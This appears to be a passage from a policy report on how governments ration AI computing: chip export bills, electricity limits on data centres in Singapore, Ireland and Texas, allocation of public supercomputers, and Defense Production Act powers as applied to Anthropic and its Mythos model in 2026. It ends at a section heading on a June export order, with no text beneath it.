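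Congress may impose stricter controls. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

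### American buyers first

Some members of Congress wanted to control exports because chips were scarce at home. In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the defence bill. The amendment (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025) states that American buyers had to wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips while manufacturers sold to China and other countries of concern.

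Before getting a licence for such a country, a company would have had to publicly announce the planned sale, including its price and quantity. American buyers would then have had at least 15 business days to claim some or all of the chips on the same terms. If a company planned to sell 10,000 chips to China and American buyers asked for 6,000, the company could export at most 4,000.

A second, much stricter condition required the company to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, and that it did not expect the sale to create one. In a lasting shortage there is always a backlog, so the bill would have worked as an export ban until the shortage ended. The bill also did not rank American buyers, so a hospital would still have had to compete with Microsoft for the chips that stayed in the country.

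Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. Both companies' positions matched their commercial interests, since Microsoft buys chips and Nvidia sells them. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule and objected that it would cover even older chips. The White House feared that the bill would undermine its plan to flood world markets with American technology, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

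The Senate passed the amendment in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final defence law. The Commerce Department then adopted much of the idea in its January 2026 rule. An exporter of H200s to China must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. But American buyers get no public notice of a planned sale and no right to claim the chips, so they depend on the exporter's certification and the bureau's checks.

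## Electricity limits on data centres and the sharing of public computers, 2019 to 2026

Chip controls limit who abroad can buy advanced hardware. A government can also limit AI at home, without regulating chips or models, by deciding which data centres get electricity. It can refuse grid connections, stop approving new data centres, set efficiency or emissions standards, or order large electricity users to switch off in an emergency.

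Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA figures quoted in *Power Before Revenue* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). That is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW). In November 2026 the IEA projected that the total would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

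The electricity shortages are mostly local. The IEA found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and that not all of them will be built. Chip packaging, memory and power equipment are also in short supply, so some projects would stall even if no government limited their power.

### Singapore's pause and competitions

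In the five years to early 2021, Singapore approved 14 data centres on state land, with a combined computing capacity of 768 megawatts (MW). In the previous five years it had approved 12, with 307 MW, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's answer to parliament, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). In 2019 the government told the industry that it would stop releasing state land for data centres and stop their development on land it had already released. The state could halt most construction this way because it owns most of Singapore's land.

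The government lifted the pause in 2022. By then about 1,000 MW of data centre capacity was in operation, and MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) announced that the country would be "more selective" about new projects. The government has since awarded capacity through two competitions.

| | Pilot, July 2023 | Second call, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
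| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |

The Economic Development Board (EDB) ran both competitions with the government's media and technology regulator. In the pilot, described in EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023), the judges looked for energy efficiency, better international connections such as undersea cables, and wider economic benefits. The second call also strongly emphasised AI computing and green energy. Its four winners received 50 MW each and must build on Jurong Island, where the state is developing a low-carbon site. They promised to power at least half their capacity from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and solar panels on the buildings, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of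 Second Data Centre* (2026).

Entrants also needed a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or lower, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*. PUE is the electricity a building uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so for every 100 MW the computers use, cooling and everything else may add at most 25 MW. PUE does not take into account what the computers are used for.

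The competitions gave the government more influence over the industry than a simple ban would have, because companies offered research partnerships and cleaner power in their bids. But EDB did not publish the scores or the weights of its criteria, so a losing company would find it hard to tell why it lost. The 2026 winners mainly rent space and power to other firms, and Singapore left them to choose most of those tenants.

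The pause was slow to affect total data centre capacity. In February 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information told parliament that Singapore had more than 1,400 MW (MDDI, 2026). That is at least 400 MW above the 2021 figure, although the pilot had awarded only about 80 MW. The 2021 and 2026 figures may not count the same things, but projects approved before 2019 probably explain much of the growth. Other demand moved to Johor in Malaysia, where developers built a large cluster of data centres. The pause saved land and electricity in Singapore, but it may not have reduced global emissions.

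The government still plans to expand data centre capacity, and in May 2024 it set a goal of adding at least 300 MW, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025). It will decide in 2028 or shortly before whether to hold a third competition.

### Ireland's connection rules

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). The Irish grid operator expects the share to reach 31% by 2034. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee heard a projection of about 35% by 2035, reported in The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

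In November 2021 the CRU told grid operators to offer data centres connections only where consistent with the electricity system's needs. The CRU said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but its criteria were so strict that they amounted to one, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

A new policy followed in December 2025. Its conditions depend on the maximum power a data centre may draw from the grid, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equal to megawatts here. According to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), sites of 10 MVA or more must provide generators or batteries, on site or electrically close, that match their maximum draw and sell into the wholesale market. Sites between 1 and 10 MVA need their own generating unit that matches their maximum draw. Within six years of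 switching on, both groups must match at least 80% of their annual use with electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland. Sites below 1 MVA are exempt.

These conditions are expensive to meet. The rules count a generator at less than its full output because it may break down. If gas generators count at 85%, a data centre that draws 100 MW needs about 118 MW of them. Running at full power all year, it would use 876 gigawatt-hours, and 80% of that, or 701 gigawatt-hours, would have to be matched by new renewable electricity. Supplying this from wind would take about 286 MW of turbines if they averaged 28% of their maximum output. In total, the developer would have to build or contract for about 400 MW of generating capacity.

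In return, a data centre that complies is exempt from mandatory curtailment in an emergency. If its generators prove unreliable, the grid operator will temporarily or permanently reduce how much power the data centre may draw.

Three environmental groups took the CRU to the High Court in April 2026. They argue that the policy breaks Irish climate law and several European and international rules, according to ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026). Their main complaints are that data centres may run on fossil fuels for six years and that the 80% requirement excludes electricity from back-up generators. At the hearing in November, the CRU's lawyers denied any breach and argued that the regulator's primary role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data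 centre framework* (2026).

The effect on emissions is less clear than either side suggests. The EU caps total emissions from large power stations and makes their owners buy permits, which would cover most big gas generators at data centres. In principle, if these generators burn more gas in Ireland, permit holders elsewhere in Europe must emit less. But Irish law also sets national targets, and gas burned in Ireland counts towards them even if emissions fall in other countries.

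The policy may also have moved part of the shortage from electricity to gas. The CRU calculated that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, more than Ireland has, and warned that the country would struggle to find enough gas in extreme cold. Data centres are to get cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). The discount lets each company weigh the saving against the cost of an interruption. But a data centre that loses its gas on a very cold day cannot run its gas generators, and the electricity grid is likely to be short of power that day too.

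### Texas: permission to switch off

Under SB 6, a law signed in June 2025, Texas instead lets large users connect but requires many of them to switch off when the grid is short of power.

Requests to connect to the Texas grid have grown much faster than the state could build power stations. Users were seeking 205 GW in October 2025, up from 56 GW a year earlier, and data centres accounted for 70% of the 2025 total, according to *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025). Peak demand on the whole grid was 85.5 GW in August 2023, a record at the time. Many of the requested projects will not be built, because a developer can apply in several places and build in one. Cheap applications attract too many applicants, as they did in the cellular licence lotteries. SB 6 therefore requires developers to pay study fees and a share of the grid's costs,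 and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

The emergency rule applies when the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has to order "firm load shed", which means cutting off customers who have paid for uninterrupted power. ERCOT did this to millions of Texans in February 2021. Large users that are not critical must now accept cuts too, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. If the grid were 3,000 MW short, switching off twenty data centres of 150 MW each could cover the whole gap without any household losing its heating.

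The law firm Pillsbury notes that this rule covers only connections made after 31 December 2025, and exempts critical industrial and natural gas facilities. The gas exemption is sensible because gas-fired power stations need the fuel. Leaving out older data centres is harder to justify on engineering grounds, although their owners built under different rules. SB 6 also created a voluntary programme in which users of 75 MW or more can reduce demand or switch to back-up generators before an emergency. Back-up generators often burn diesel, so this may help the grid but worsen air quality.

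On 23 July 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas issued an order that was one of the first big tests of the law. It requires a Crusoe data centre that shares a site with the Goodnight wind farm to be able to cut its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, if necessary by physically opening the circuit breakers, Utility Dive reported. ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", according to the law firm White & Case.

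The commission also barred the data centre from programmes that pay users to reduce demand. Ensign, one of the companies in the case, objected that this would deprive ERCOT of useful flexibility, but the commission rejected the argument. It makes sense not to pay a company for cuts it already has to make, but Ensign's objection was reasonable for the hours before an emergency, when a paid reduction might prevent it.

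Texas was still working out its wider connection rules in 2026. In March the Public Utility Commission of Texas published draft rules for users of 75 MW or more, with financial commitments intended to stop utilities from building lines for projects that never go ahead (Boldt, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). In June it approved a new ERCOT process for assessing large electricity requests (Public Utility Commission of Texas, *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*, 2026).

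### Choosing between uses

Singapore, Ireland and Texas limit data centres or their electricity. None of their schemes limits how many requests a person may send to an AI model, or for what purpose. A user in Ireland may not notice a limit on Irish data centres, because a provider can answer the user's requests from another country.

The novelist Sally Rooney objected to a data centre in County Mayo, arguing that much of what data centres do is "pointless" advertising. The project lost its planning permission in September 2026, but on climate grounds, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). The American developer had chosen Mayo because electricity was short around Dublin.

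Rejecting the data centre blocked any useful work it would have done as well as the advertising. A smaller power limit would not have targeted only the advertising either. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MW, of which 50 serve advertisers, 40 train a new model and 10 serve hospitals, and the government cuts its limit to 90 MW. If hospitals pay the operator the least per unit of electricity used, the operator has a reason to drop all of their work and keep the rest.

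To protect the hospitals, officials would have to rank the uses, make the operator label its jobs and check the labels. They could use token counts to estimate roughly how much energy each job uses. Agreeing on the ranking would be harder. Advertising, for example, pays for free services, including some AI chatbots, so a rule against it might hurt users who cannot afford a subscription.

A price on electricity or emissions would avoid this ranking. Public hospitals might then need a grant to pay it, but giving them one is simpler than inspecting what every data centre computes.

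### Duties towards applicants and neighbours

A government that rations grid connections usually has to work through utilities, which have legal duties to their customers. EU law requires grid operators to apply objective rules and not discriminate between users. An operator may refuse access if it lacks capacity, but it must give proper reasons, and the applicant can take the dispute to the regulator. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Irish policy requires the operator to explain a refusal in sufficient detail and base it on "objective and justified criteria".

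Texas law forbids a utility to give one customer an unreasonable advantage over others in the same class. This permits a special rule for all users above 75 MW, but a utility that favoured one AI company over an identical rival would probably violate it. Under rules published in the Texas Register (2026), the state's official journal of regulations, ERCOT has 120 days to study an arrangement for a data centre to share a site with an existing power station. The commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, attach conditions or refuse.

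These duties would make it difficult for a utility to favour "good" AI on its own initiative. A substation's capacity limit is the same whether the next customer designs medicines or writes advertisements. If a legislature wants utilities to distinguish between such customers, it probably has to say so in law and define the categories.

Companies may also dispute who has the power to impose a rule. Texas approved standards requiring large electricity users to stay connected through brief disturbances, because the grid can become unbalanced if many disconnect at once. Data-centre companies argued that ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, had no authority to regulate retail customers, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

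Opponents of an approval can also go to court. The British government approved a 90 MW data centre in Buckinghamshire without requiring an environmental impact assessment, and two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the decision. The government later stopped defending it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over "serious logical error" in data centre approval*. The legal question in both the Irish and British cases is whether officials followed environmental law, so judges do not have to decide how much AI a country needs.

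### Sharing out public computers

When the state owns the computers, it can ask applicants what they want to do before granting them time, as public research computers have done for decades. In the Netherlands, researchers who want a large share of the national supercomputer, Snellius, apply to the Dutch Research Council. SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch research and education, handles small requests.

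*Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) examines how SURF should share a small quantum computer due to open in 2026. Quantum computers can solve certain problems much faster than ordinary ones, but they are scarce and costly. SURF's will have 16 qubits, the basic units of quantum information. It belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership that buys advanced computers with money from the EU, its member states and private companies.

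EuroHPC controls half of the machine's time and allocates it under the partnership's rules. A group of Dutch, Belgian and French institutions controls the other half. EuroHPC offers its share mainly to European researchers, who pay nothing but must publish their results openly. Small companies can also apply. EuroHPC may sell at most 20% of its share, or 10% of the machine's total time, to commercial users, who skip the scientific review.

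Lane and colleagues start from the idea that the institutions would divide the half they control fairly by satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Deciding what makes a claim strong is hard. Ranking proposals by scientific merit favours teams that already have money and experience, but reserving time for beginners may delay important discoveries. The institutions also have to choose between research with quick social benefits and exploratory work that might matter more later.

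Participants at a workshop in February 2025 suggested that SURF handle the first conflict in stages, starting with training new users and shifting towards scientific merit once more people know how to use the machine. They also suggested giving the newest equipment to leading research and opening older equipment to the public. Many thought SURF should sell time only to the extent that the income improved access for everyone else, but some wanted it to earn as much as possible from a scarce machine. The participants came from SURF, research institutions, a Dutch government inspectorate and a quantum policy centre, so the companies and foreign researchers whose access they discussed had little say.

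They did not solve the problem of enforcement. If research and development gets priority, companies will describe ordinary commercial work as research. Nobody can watch a quantum program run without disturbing it, and several participants thought it too intrusive to require users to hand over their code. They proposed asking users for detailed plans instead, and having experts check whether an ordinary computer could do the job. The expert check would transfer well to AI, because a reviewer could direct a team to a smaller model or cheaper chips before refusing its request.

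Proportional shares work less well for training large AI models, which requires many chips at once. A team that needs 4,000 chips for six months may get nothing useful out of 200. In April 2025 India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI from 67 applicants and gave it the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months to build a language model. In May 2024 a US pilot programme for AI research divided its first round of computing time among 35 projects. The US approach supports more researchers and avoids risking so much on one choice, but it is unlikely to produce a frontier model.

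### Rights to computing power

People who lose access to a public computer, or to a commercial one that the state is rationing, may want to challenge the decision. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) suggests that people may eventually need enforceable rights to computing power. AI companies already divide it among users through price tiers and "routers", programs that decide how much computing each question gets. Caputo argues that if access becomes essential to modern life, companies or governments may need rules on who gets it, and users may need a way to contest limits.

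Caputo draws on administrative law, the rules that govern decisions by public agencies. In the United States, an agency generally has to give its real reasons and consider the evidence before it. People affected by a new rule get notice and can comment on it, and someone whose individual case is at stake may be entitled to a hearing. Under similar rules for a public AI computer, if officials halved a university's allocation, the university could have the right to learn why, respond, and appeal to someone who had not made the decision.

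A right to a fair procedure would not guarantee anyone a particular amount of computing. The university could win its appeal because officials had ignored evidence, then receive the same share when they reconsidered. A right to a minimum amount would be stronger, but somebody would have to pay for it and revise the amount as models changed. Caputo offers the idea as a starting point and leaves these details open.

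Procedures also take time. Officials dividing next year's chip-hours can hear objections before they decide, but a Texas data centre has only 30 minutes to switch off when ERCOT orders it to, which is too short for a hearing. In an emergency, the user would have to comply immediately and challenge the order afterwards.

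## Priority for the government: the Defense Production Act and Mythos, February to May 2026

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the US government move its own orders to the front of a company's queue. Congress passed the Act for the Korean War, but agencies also use it in peacetime. They placed more than 2.5 million priority orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or nearly 1,000 a day, according to GAO figures in the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

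In February 2026 the Defense Secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to its Mythos model, but did not invoke the Act.

### What Title I allows

The law, printed in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the President two powers. He may require any company capable of the work to accept contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform them before any others. He may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for the same purpose. A priority order leaves the company to deal with its other customers, while an allocation can determine what those customers get.

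"National defense" includes energy, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as the armed forces. Past uses range from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The powers do not cover employment contracts, so the government could not use them to make an individual engineer do a job.

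The President must make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence. The second is that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. In March 2020 President Trump made both findings for protective equipment, ventilators and other medical resources for COVID-19, and let the Secretary of Health and Human Services control their distribution.

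The test may not cover AI, and the courts have not settled the question. It restricts control over a "material", while the allocation power also covers services, which Congress added in 1991 without changing the test. The government could argue that running an AI model for customers is a service, so it can decide who gets access without making either finding. An AI company could reply that the Act's definition of materials includes technical information and services that accompany the use of a product, and that Congress had no obvious reason to protect buyers of bandages better than buyers of computing power.

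### Ratings and refusals

The Commerce Department runs the priority system for most industrial goods and services. Commerce lets the Defense Department rate its own contracts, according to a guide from NDIA, a defence industry association. A DO rating puts an order ahead of all unrated work. A DX rating, for the most urgent defence programmes, puts an order ahead of DO orders as well.

All orders with the same rating rank equally. If two conflict, the company fills the one with the earlier delivery date first. Priority inflation, which ruined the A-1 rating in 1941, could therefore happen again if agencies rated too many orders for the same scarce chips.

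The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, Part 700 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the detailed rules. A company must normally accept a rated order even if it is fully booked, because rated orders take priority over unrated work. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet.

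A company may refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment, or if the company does not supply the item or perform the service. It may also refuse to supply something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This exception could protect an unreleased model that a developer uses only for research. The Commerce Department can override these grounds for refusal.

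Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine, which Congress set in 1950, would hardly trouble a large AI company, but the threat of prison for executives is more serious.

The Act also protects companies that obey its orders. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody owes damages for a delay or other failure that results from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In return, a supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms.

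### A priority order for computing power

Suppose the Defense Department wants to use an AI model to check military software for flaws, and needs 150 units of work an hour for three months from 1 June. The AI company rents enough chips from a cloud provider to do 1,000 units an hour, and ordinary customers are using all of that capacity.

A contracting officer sends the company an order with a DO rating, the amount, specific dates, a signature and a statement that the rules on rated orders apply. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. The company can't refuse the order on the grounds that its chips are busy.

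The company can do 100 units of the work on the chips it already rents, which leaves 900 for ordinary customers, a cut of 10%. It could instead free up chips by delaying some of its own research. The other 50 units of work involve secret software and need servers with no connection to the public internet. The company has no such servers, so it orders them from the cloud provider and passes on the DO rating.

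The cloud provider must now put this order ahead of its unrated orders, including those from customers with no connection to the Defense Department or the first AI company, such as a hospital or a rival AI company. If the provider needs a network switch to connect the servers, it passes the same rating on to the manufacturer.

None of these businesses has to consider whether another business could delay less important customers instead. The hospital can't sue the cloud provider for damages. Its best protection would be a priority rating of its own, which the government could grant under the Act because health resources can qualify.

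Suppose a DX order for 950 units an hour arrives. The company has to fill that order first, using the 1,000 units on its ordinary chips. The DO order drops from 100 units there to the remaining 50, and ordinary customers get nothing until one of the orders ends. The Act does not reserve a minimum share for civilians.

### The Pentagon's threat

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract did not allow the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to these limits, but in January Hegseth had ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts must allow "any lawful use".

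The Biden administration had already used the Act on AI companies, but only to make them report on their training and safety tests under Title VII, which lets the government collect information. Hegseth appeared to be threatening to use Title I, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the strength of the government's case depends on what it demands. The government could demand the existing service ahead of other customers, the same model on different terms, or a retrained model from Anthropic.

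The government's case is strongest if it only wants to be served before other customers. Agencies routinely use priority orders to buy software and computing services. But the Pentagon did not need priority, because it already had access to Claude. It objected to the limits on how it could use Claude.

### The same model on different terms

If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was asking for an existing product, because the weights and abilities would stay the same and only the contract would change. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone.

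The refusal rules help Anthropic, since a company may reject a buyer that will not accept its regular terms. The ban on treating rated orders worse than comparable ones may not help the government either if other customers face the same limits. But the Commerce Department can override a refusal, and the government could use its allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate.

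Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this wording favours the government, although neither side is certain to win. The history is less favourable to the government, which has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites.

The Commerce Department's rules reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the economy. The Pentagon's complaint was about a usage limit, not a shortage. The words "upon such conditions" may be broad enough to cover the demand to remove that limit, but this would considerably stretch a power over scarce supplies.

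### A retrained model

The Pentagon might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security also believe that the Act can force companies to make products they do not ordinarily sell. In March 2020 President Trump ordered officials to use the Act to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators, which it had never sold. General Motors was already preparing to build them and did not contest the order, so the episode is weak evidence of what a court would allow.

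Baker responds that if Congress had wanted to compel companies to supply new products, it should have said so clearly. The refusal rules support this view, because they let a company turn down an order for a service it does not perform. Courts are also reluctant to find vast powers in unclear laws, a principle known as the major questions doctrine.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because Congress had chosen not to give it that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law on court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies. The government would therefore have a better case for forced retraining than the FBI had against Apple, but a weaker one than it would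 have for changing the terms of a contract.

If Anthropic had received an order, it would probably have complied under protest to avoid criminal penalties and, within days, asked a court to suspend the order. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat persuaded the company to give in. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which put more pressure on Anthropic.

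Anthropic did not concede, and the government issued no order under the Act by the deadline. Instead, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The designation was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's earlier threat, because the government had little reason to compel Anthropic to provide Claude if it was too risky for military suppliers to use.

### Mythos and the 70 extra organisations

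In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic chose these organisations itself. It then proposed adding about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120. White House officials objected on security grounds. According to press reports, some also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint.

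The security objection has some merit, because each additional organisation brings more accounts that an attacker could steal and more employees who might misuse the model. But each also has software flaws to fix, and those flaws would remain longer if it were denied access. The balance depends on the organisation. A company that maintains software for thousands of hospitals offers a larger benefit than one that protects only its own website, and either could be dangerous if it is careless.

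The concern about capacity is difficult to judge. Anthropic knew much more than the White House about its own chips, but it had a commercial interest in adding customers. Heavy users of its other models had been hitting their limits in late March, so a shortage was plausible. But a company can cap how much each organisation uses, and the number of organisations is a poor guide to how much computing they need.

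### What a formal order would have required

A priority order could have dealt with the capacity concern without keeping anyone out. Suppose Mythos can serve 100 units of work an hour. The government wants 20, the existing organisations 60 and the new ones 84. Under a priority order, the government gets all 20 and the others share the remaining 80, which is 56% of the 144 they want.

To place a priority order, an agency would have had to decide how much service it needed, specify dates and sign a contract. The order would have tested the claim about capacity, because Anthropic would have had to deliver the service or explain why it couldn't. But it would not have addressed the security concern, since the 70 organisations could still have used whatever capacity remained.

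Keeping them out under Title I would have taken an allocation.

| | Informal objection | Priority order | Allocation of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government must do | Tell the company it objects | Place a rated contract with an amount and dates | Issue an allocation order, perhaps after the "scarce and critical" findings |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | On limited grounds | Only if it is unable to comply |
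| Effect on the 70 organisations | Excluded if the company agrees | Served after the government | Officials could set their share, perhaps at zero |
| Protection if customers sue | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

An allocation would have been much harder to justify than a priority order. If the "scarce and critical" test applied, Anthropic's statement that it had enough computing power would have undermined a finding of scarcity. The government could have replied that access was scarce because Anthropic let so few organisations use the model, but that shortage would have been Anthropic's choice. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the government also should not use allocations to ration goods or services at the retail level.

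The government might have relied on *Steuart*, the wartime fuel oil case, to argue that it could withhold access entirely. But the dealer in that case had broken rationing rules, whereas the 70 organisations had broken none. The White House wanted to keep them out mainly because of what might happen if they had access.

The informal objection avoided these difficulties because it needed no finding, contract or published reasons, and it left no order for Anthropic or the excluded organisations to challenge. Anthropic was legally free to go ahead, but it had reason to be cautious because it was already in dispute with the Pentagon and the government had other powers it could use.

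A company that gives way to such pressure may also lack the Act's protection from contract claims, which covers compliance with "a rule, regulation, or order" issued under it. One helpful precedent is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), in which a federal appeals court overturned an award of about $25 million to the airline and accepted that informal requests for priority could excuse late deliveries. McDonnell Douglas had delivered airliners late to Eastern in the 1960s, partly because the government had asked it, often informally, to put military work for the Vietnam War first.

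A formal priority system backed those requests, which concerned military orders that the government could have rated. In April the government objected to other customers' access and did not ask Anthropic to fill a particular order first. If Anthropic had already signed contracts with some of the 70 organisations, it could not have counted on the same defence.

### The bill to narrow Title I

Critics of the Act want tighter limits on all its powers. In *The Defense Production Act* (Cato Institute, 2026), Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have turned a law for mobilising industry in wartime into a general tool of economic intervention. This criticism is mainly about subsidies, but the broad meaning of "national defense" applies to priority orders too.

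The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), a House bill, would narrow the President's power under Title I to control the civilian distribution of a material. The President would still need the two existing findings, but would also have to be responding to a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, each declared under the relevant procedure. The controls could last up to a year and be extended once, by up to 180 days.

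The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three kinds of emergency as conditions for any use of Title I, but the bill adds them only to the paragraph on civilian distribution. An agency could still place an ordinary priority order without an emergency, although the contract would have to be "necessary" for national defence and no longer just "appropriate".

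The bill keeps the word "material" in that paragraph, so it would not settle whether the limits apply to an AI service. The requirement for an emergency is also a limited check, since the President can declare a national emergency himself.

Other parts of the bill would strengthen the government's position by raising the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 and letting agencies waive their own rules to speed up purchases of critical technologies. If AI models counted as critical technologies, an agency might waive the grounds for refusal that Anthropic could have used in February.

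The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 and sent it to the full House on 15 April. In June the sponsor, Warren Davidson, offered its text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

### When the powers expire

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. Congress let the main powers lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. It then extended them to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September 2026.

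Congress has since extended the powers again, but only until 11 December 2026. The extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes the expiry date but not the powers. It was part of a government funding law, which the Senate passed by 90 to 6 in August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September. The President signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). H.R. 7688 would extend the powers to 30 September 2031, but in early December Congress had not passed it, and the annual defence bill was still pending.

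If the powers lapse, companies must still carry out rated contracts they have already accepted, but agencies cannot place new ones or add ratings to existing unrated contracts. Companies' protection from damages does not expire. Haynes Boone thinks agencies could still place rated orders under broad purchasing contracts that already carried a rating, which would give the government an advantage if it had signed such a contract with an AI company before the lapse.

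The government would also keep an older power over military supplies under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. That section covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces and does not mention services, so it would suit an order for chips much better than an order for access to a model running in someone else's data centre.

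## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In April 2026 the White House objected to Anthropic's plans for Mythos but issued no order. In June the Commerce Department issued one under export law. The order was aimed at foreigners, but for two weeks no customer, American or foreign, could use Anthropic's two most capable models.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

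### From the order to its withdrawal

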